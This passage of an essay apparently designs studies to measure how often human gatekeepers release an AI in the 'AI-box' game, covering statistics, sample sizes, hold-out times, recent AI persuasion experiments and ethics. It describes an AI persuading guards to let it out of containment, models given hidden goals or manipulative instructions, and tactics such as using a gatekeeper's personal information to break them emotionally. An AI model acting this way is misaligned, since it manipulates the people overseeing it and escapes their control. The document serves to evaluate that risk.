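To tell a persuasive AI player from a persuadable gatekeeper, the researchers can fit a model with an effect for each:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β + u + v

Here p is the probability of a release in a given game, β sets that probability when both players are average, u is the AI player's persuasiveness and v is the gatekeeper's persuadability. The model treats u and v as draws from two bell-shaped distributions centred on zero and estimates each one's width. Additional terms can account for the bonus and the public interview.

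Each gatekeeper has to play at least twice, against different AI players. With one game each, the data can't show whether a gatekeeper who didn't release the AI is stubborn or was lucky that day. The gatekeeper knows what to expect in the second game, so the statistical model also needs a term for the order of play. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same kind of model for opinions, with effects for the persuader, the person persuaded, and the number of conversations that person had already had.

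The failure rate is an average over all pairings, and it can differ from the result for average players. Suppose β is −2, so that an average AI player gets past an average gatekeeper 12% of the time, and u + v has a standard deviation of 2. The rate over all pairings is then about 22%, because unusually persuasive AI players and unusually persuadable gatekeepers raise it by more than the others can lower it. A report that gave only the 12% would understate the failure rate by nearly half.

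### How many games?

For independent games, the number needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

If the true failure rate is 50%, about 96 games give a margin of error of ten percentage points, and 385 give a margin of five. A five-point margin is too coarse if the true rate is about 5%. Narrowing the margin to two points at that rate takes 457 games.

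Clustering raises these numbers when the same people play the AI repeatedly. The table shows what would be needed to estimate a 50% failure rate to within five percentage points if the results of one AI player's games had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.5.

| Games per AI player | AI players, correlation 0.1 | Total games | AI players, correlation 0.5 | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 385 | 385 |
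| 2 | 212 | 424 | 289 | 578 |
| 5 | 108 | 540 | 231 | 1,155 |
| 20 | 56 | 1,120 | 203 | 4,060 |

If the correlation is high, having each person play the AI 20 times multiplies the number of games but barely reduces the number of people needed. There is some reason to hope it is low. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that individual persuaders within a class, such as elite debaters or ordinary online workers, differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points on a 100-point opinion scale, while the classes themselves moved opinions by about five to ten points. But those conversations lasted 14 minutes on average, and box players have hours to use a prepared script, so differences in skill may matter more. A pilot study could estimate the correlation before researchers choose a sample size. The table also assumes that each gatekeeper plays once, and repeat games by the same gatekeeper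 would require a further adjustment.

The cost is modest for a psychology experiment. Hackenburg's team paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour and the winners of an online persuasion tournament £24. At those wages, 540 two-hour games with tournament winners playing the AI would cost about £39,000 before bonuses. With professional canvassers at £140 an hour instead, the total would be about £164,000.

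Comparing two conditions takes more games than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a larger bonus cuts the failure rate from 50% to 40%, a study needs about 390 independent games with each bonus.

### How long can a gatekeeper hold out?

Every hold is censored, as Alexei's was, meaning that nobody knows what the gatekeeper would have done with more time. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They study the time until death, and count each surviving patient only for as long as they observed that patient.

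Eight of the individually listed games have a known length. Tarwedge released the AI after about two and a half hours, and McFadzean and Ra's housemate each released it after about four. The other five gatekeepers held out for between 80 minutes and five hours. Dividing releases by games gives three in eight, or 38%, but this assumes that a gatekeeper whose game stopped after 80 minutes would have held out for four hours.

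The Kaplan–Meier method avoids that mistake. At each release time k, it takes the number of gatekeepers still playing, n, and the number who gave way, d, and multiplies together the shares who held:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_k/n_k), for all release times k up to t

S(t) is the estimated chance that a gatekeeper is still holding out at time t. At two and a half hours, one of the six gatekeepers still playing gave way, so S is 5/6. At four hours, two of the four still playing gave way, which multiplies S by 1/2 and leaves 42%. The estimated failure rate is therefore 58% at four hours. At two hours it is zero, because no gatekeeper in these eight games had given way by then.

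Eight games are far too few to make these figures reliable, and 58% is also probably too high. The method assumes that games stop for reasons unrelated to how close the gatekeeper is to giving way. Alexei's fixed departure fits that assumption, but a bored gatekeeper leaves at the two-hour minimum while a wavering one stays to talk, so the people still playing at four hours are easier to persuade than those who left. A proper study would choose each game's length at random in advance and not reveal it to the gatekeeper.

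With enough games, researchers could also estimate the hazard, which is the rate at which gatekeepers who have not yet released the AI do so. If the hazard is constant, even a small chance of failure per session soon adds up. A guard with a 1% chance of releasing the AI in each two-hour session has a chance of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of releasing it over a 40-hour week.

A constant hazard is a strong assumption, because the guards who are easiest to persuade tend to give way first, which lowers the hazard among those who remain. Suppose that one guard in ten has a 10% chance of giving way in each session and the other nine would never give way. The failure rate in the first session is again 1%, but after 40 hours only 8.8% of guards have given way, and the total can never exceed 10% however long the AI talks. The AI player may also run out of arguments, and the guard may learn to recognise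 its methods.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) saw something like this learning in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their language model became less persuasive over a ten-question quiz, apparently because people discovered that its answers were unreliable. The human persuaders did not become less persuasive.

The hazard could also rise within a game. Tuxedage found one of his tactics far more effective when he used it last, because he needed time to immerse the gatekeeper in the story. Over weeks, a guard might grow fond of the AI or get tired. Repeating one-off games can't show whether this happens, so the researchers would have to bring the same guards back to the same AI player day after day.

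### What recent experiments have measured

No controlled study seems to have tested a language model against human gatekeepers in a box game. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 meet parts of the standard and show that most of the design is practical.

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to a proper measurement. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, they compared several language models with 295 human persuaders, using random assignment and a control group that had a neutral chat. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The 56 elite debaters had chosen the topics themselves, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters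 did. The study therefore didn't depend on amateurs of unknown effort, as role-plays do when amateurs play the AI.

A change of opinion has no threshold that corresponds to opening the box. The nearest figure is that 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various classes of human. But these people had not resolved to resist, and nobody paid them to. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 on a scale has also given up much less than a gatekeeper who lets the AI out.

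In the second experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. An AI-box study that uses people to play the AI may therefore underestimate a machine without those limits, and researchers who use a machine have to report how fast the rules allowed it to reply.

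In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The experiment measured real donations instead of stated opinions, but giving to a children's charity doesn't violate any duty, and £1 is less than the stake in almost any AI-box game played for money. When the team offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, it no longer detected an effect from either the canvassers or the AI. A gatekeeper can't take back a release, so a study should record the decision at the time and ask again a week later.

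The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to paying people to resist persuasion. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had been assigned, which was sometimes wrong. The preregistered study had 1,242 participants, 180 of whom took the quiz alone as a control group. Despite the payment for correct answers, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did.

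Neither percentage is a failure rate. Each question had only two possible answers, and some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong one without any help. The quiz takers were also trying to find out which answer was true, and had been told only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful, whereas a gatekeeper knows from the start that the winning answer is to keep the AI in.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) shows how to assign the roles. Its second experiment paired online participants and randomly made one member of each pair the persuader and the other the target. The persuaders answered the questions themselves before arguing about them. The researchers chose the sample size by simulating the analysis on pilot data, and 401 people finished, which gave 263 targets across four conditions. They dropped six questions on which the language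 model conceded to the target most often. A box study would need a rule for such concessions, because a hold provides little evidence about the gatekeeper if the AI player gave up. The experiment again measured answers to questions rather than decisions about releasing an AI.

Several of these studies relied on participants from one or two countries. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal, and in one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. The control group read cards that argued for the same side. Afterwards, participants decided whether to commit to an action and whether to commit money to it. The results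 differed between subjects and between countries, so a failure rate from British volunteers might not hold elsewhere. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict its success, which is a good reason to count releases and not just manipulative messages. Unlike gatekeepers, though, the participants made their own choices about money and policy and had no instructions to refuse.

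Finding advice convincing doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour either. Maier and colleagues asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. People rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human's. Yet the average donation was £26 with AI advice, £28 with human advice and £30 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. The advisers had no instructions to push in either direction, so this was not a test of persuasion. Still, it is a reason for caution about reports from gatekeepers such as Alexei, who didn't release the AI but said afterwards that his opponent was very persuasive. Only 64% of those who talked to a human believed that they had, so a box study should also ask gatekeepers who they think is playing the AI.

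In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, then learned that they were free to go. When they said goodbye, the chatbot answered with a farewell message, and the researchers measured how much longer they stayed. The researchers paid for the extra minutes but didn't mention this in advance, so that nobody would stay for the money. The same method would show how much control an AI player has over the length of a game. Staying to talk is a step towards a release in some games, but it is not itself a release.

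Using a language model as the AI player would solve the shortage of people willing to take that role. If the question is how often one specific model gets out, the clustering penalty also disappears, because there are no other AI players to generalise to. But the model may refuse to play. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, whereas earlier models almost never refused. Researchers should report refusals separately, because counting them as holds would attribute to the gatekeeper an outcome that came from the model's training.

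### Ethical limits

The AI-box game would be hard to get past an ethics board, because the 2002 protocol frees the AI player from "all ethical constraints that usually govern persuasive argument". Byzantine Laser raised a similar problem about simulated prison experiments in the forum thread.

Players have reported distress. Tuxedage wrote that trying to damage Alexei's psyche had left him open to damage himself, and that the loss affected him for days. Some of the tactics he invented disgusted him. He also warned that a good enough AI player risks causing emotional trauma. Other readers couldn't see how text in a chat window could do this. One commenter said that strong AI players look for personal information about the gatekeeper and use it to break them emotionally.

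An ethics committee would want to protect both players. Research participants can normally stop whenever they like, which conflicts with a two-hour minimum. The study could pay the full wage to anyone who leaves and reserve the bonus for gatekeepers who stay and keep the AI in. It should count departures separately, because a gatekeeper who leaves early has neither released the AI nor shown that they would have kept it in. The researchers should also check on both players some days later. Having a language model play the AI would spare one person from trying to hurt another, but it would not protect the gatekeeper.

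Akbulut and colleagues held that researchers can't defend causing real harm to participants, and used low-level harms as an indicator of larger ones. Their participants finished with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure they understood what had happened. A box study could copy this debriefing. It could also match strangers under code names and ban research into the gatekeeper's life, threats against real people, and attempts to provoke a breakdown.

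Banning a tactic changes the rules of the experiment, and so changes the failure rate it measures. Tuxedage had one method that made him uncomfortable even to think about, and he kept it as a last resort. SoundLogic told him that it would have worked if done right, but would have left SoundLogic "really seriously upset at you for a long time". An ethics committee would probably forbid that method, and the study would then measure how often gatekeepers give way to an AI that observes limits a hostile AI could ignore.
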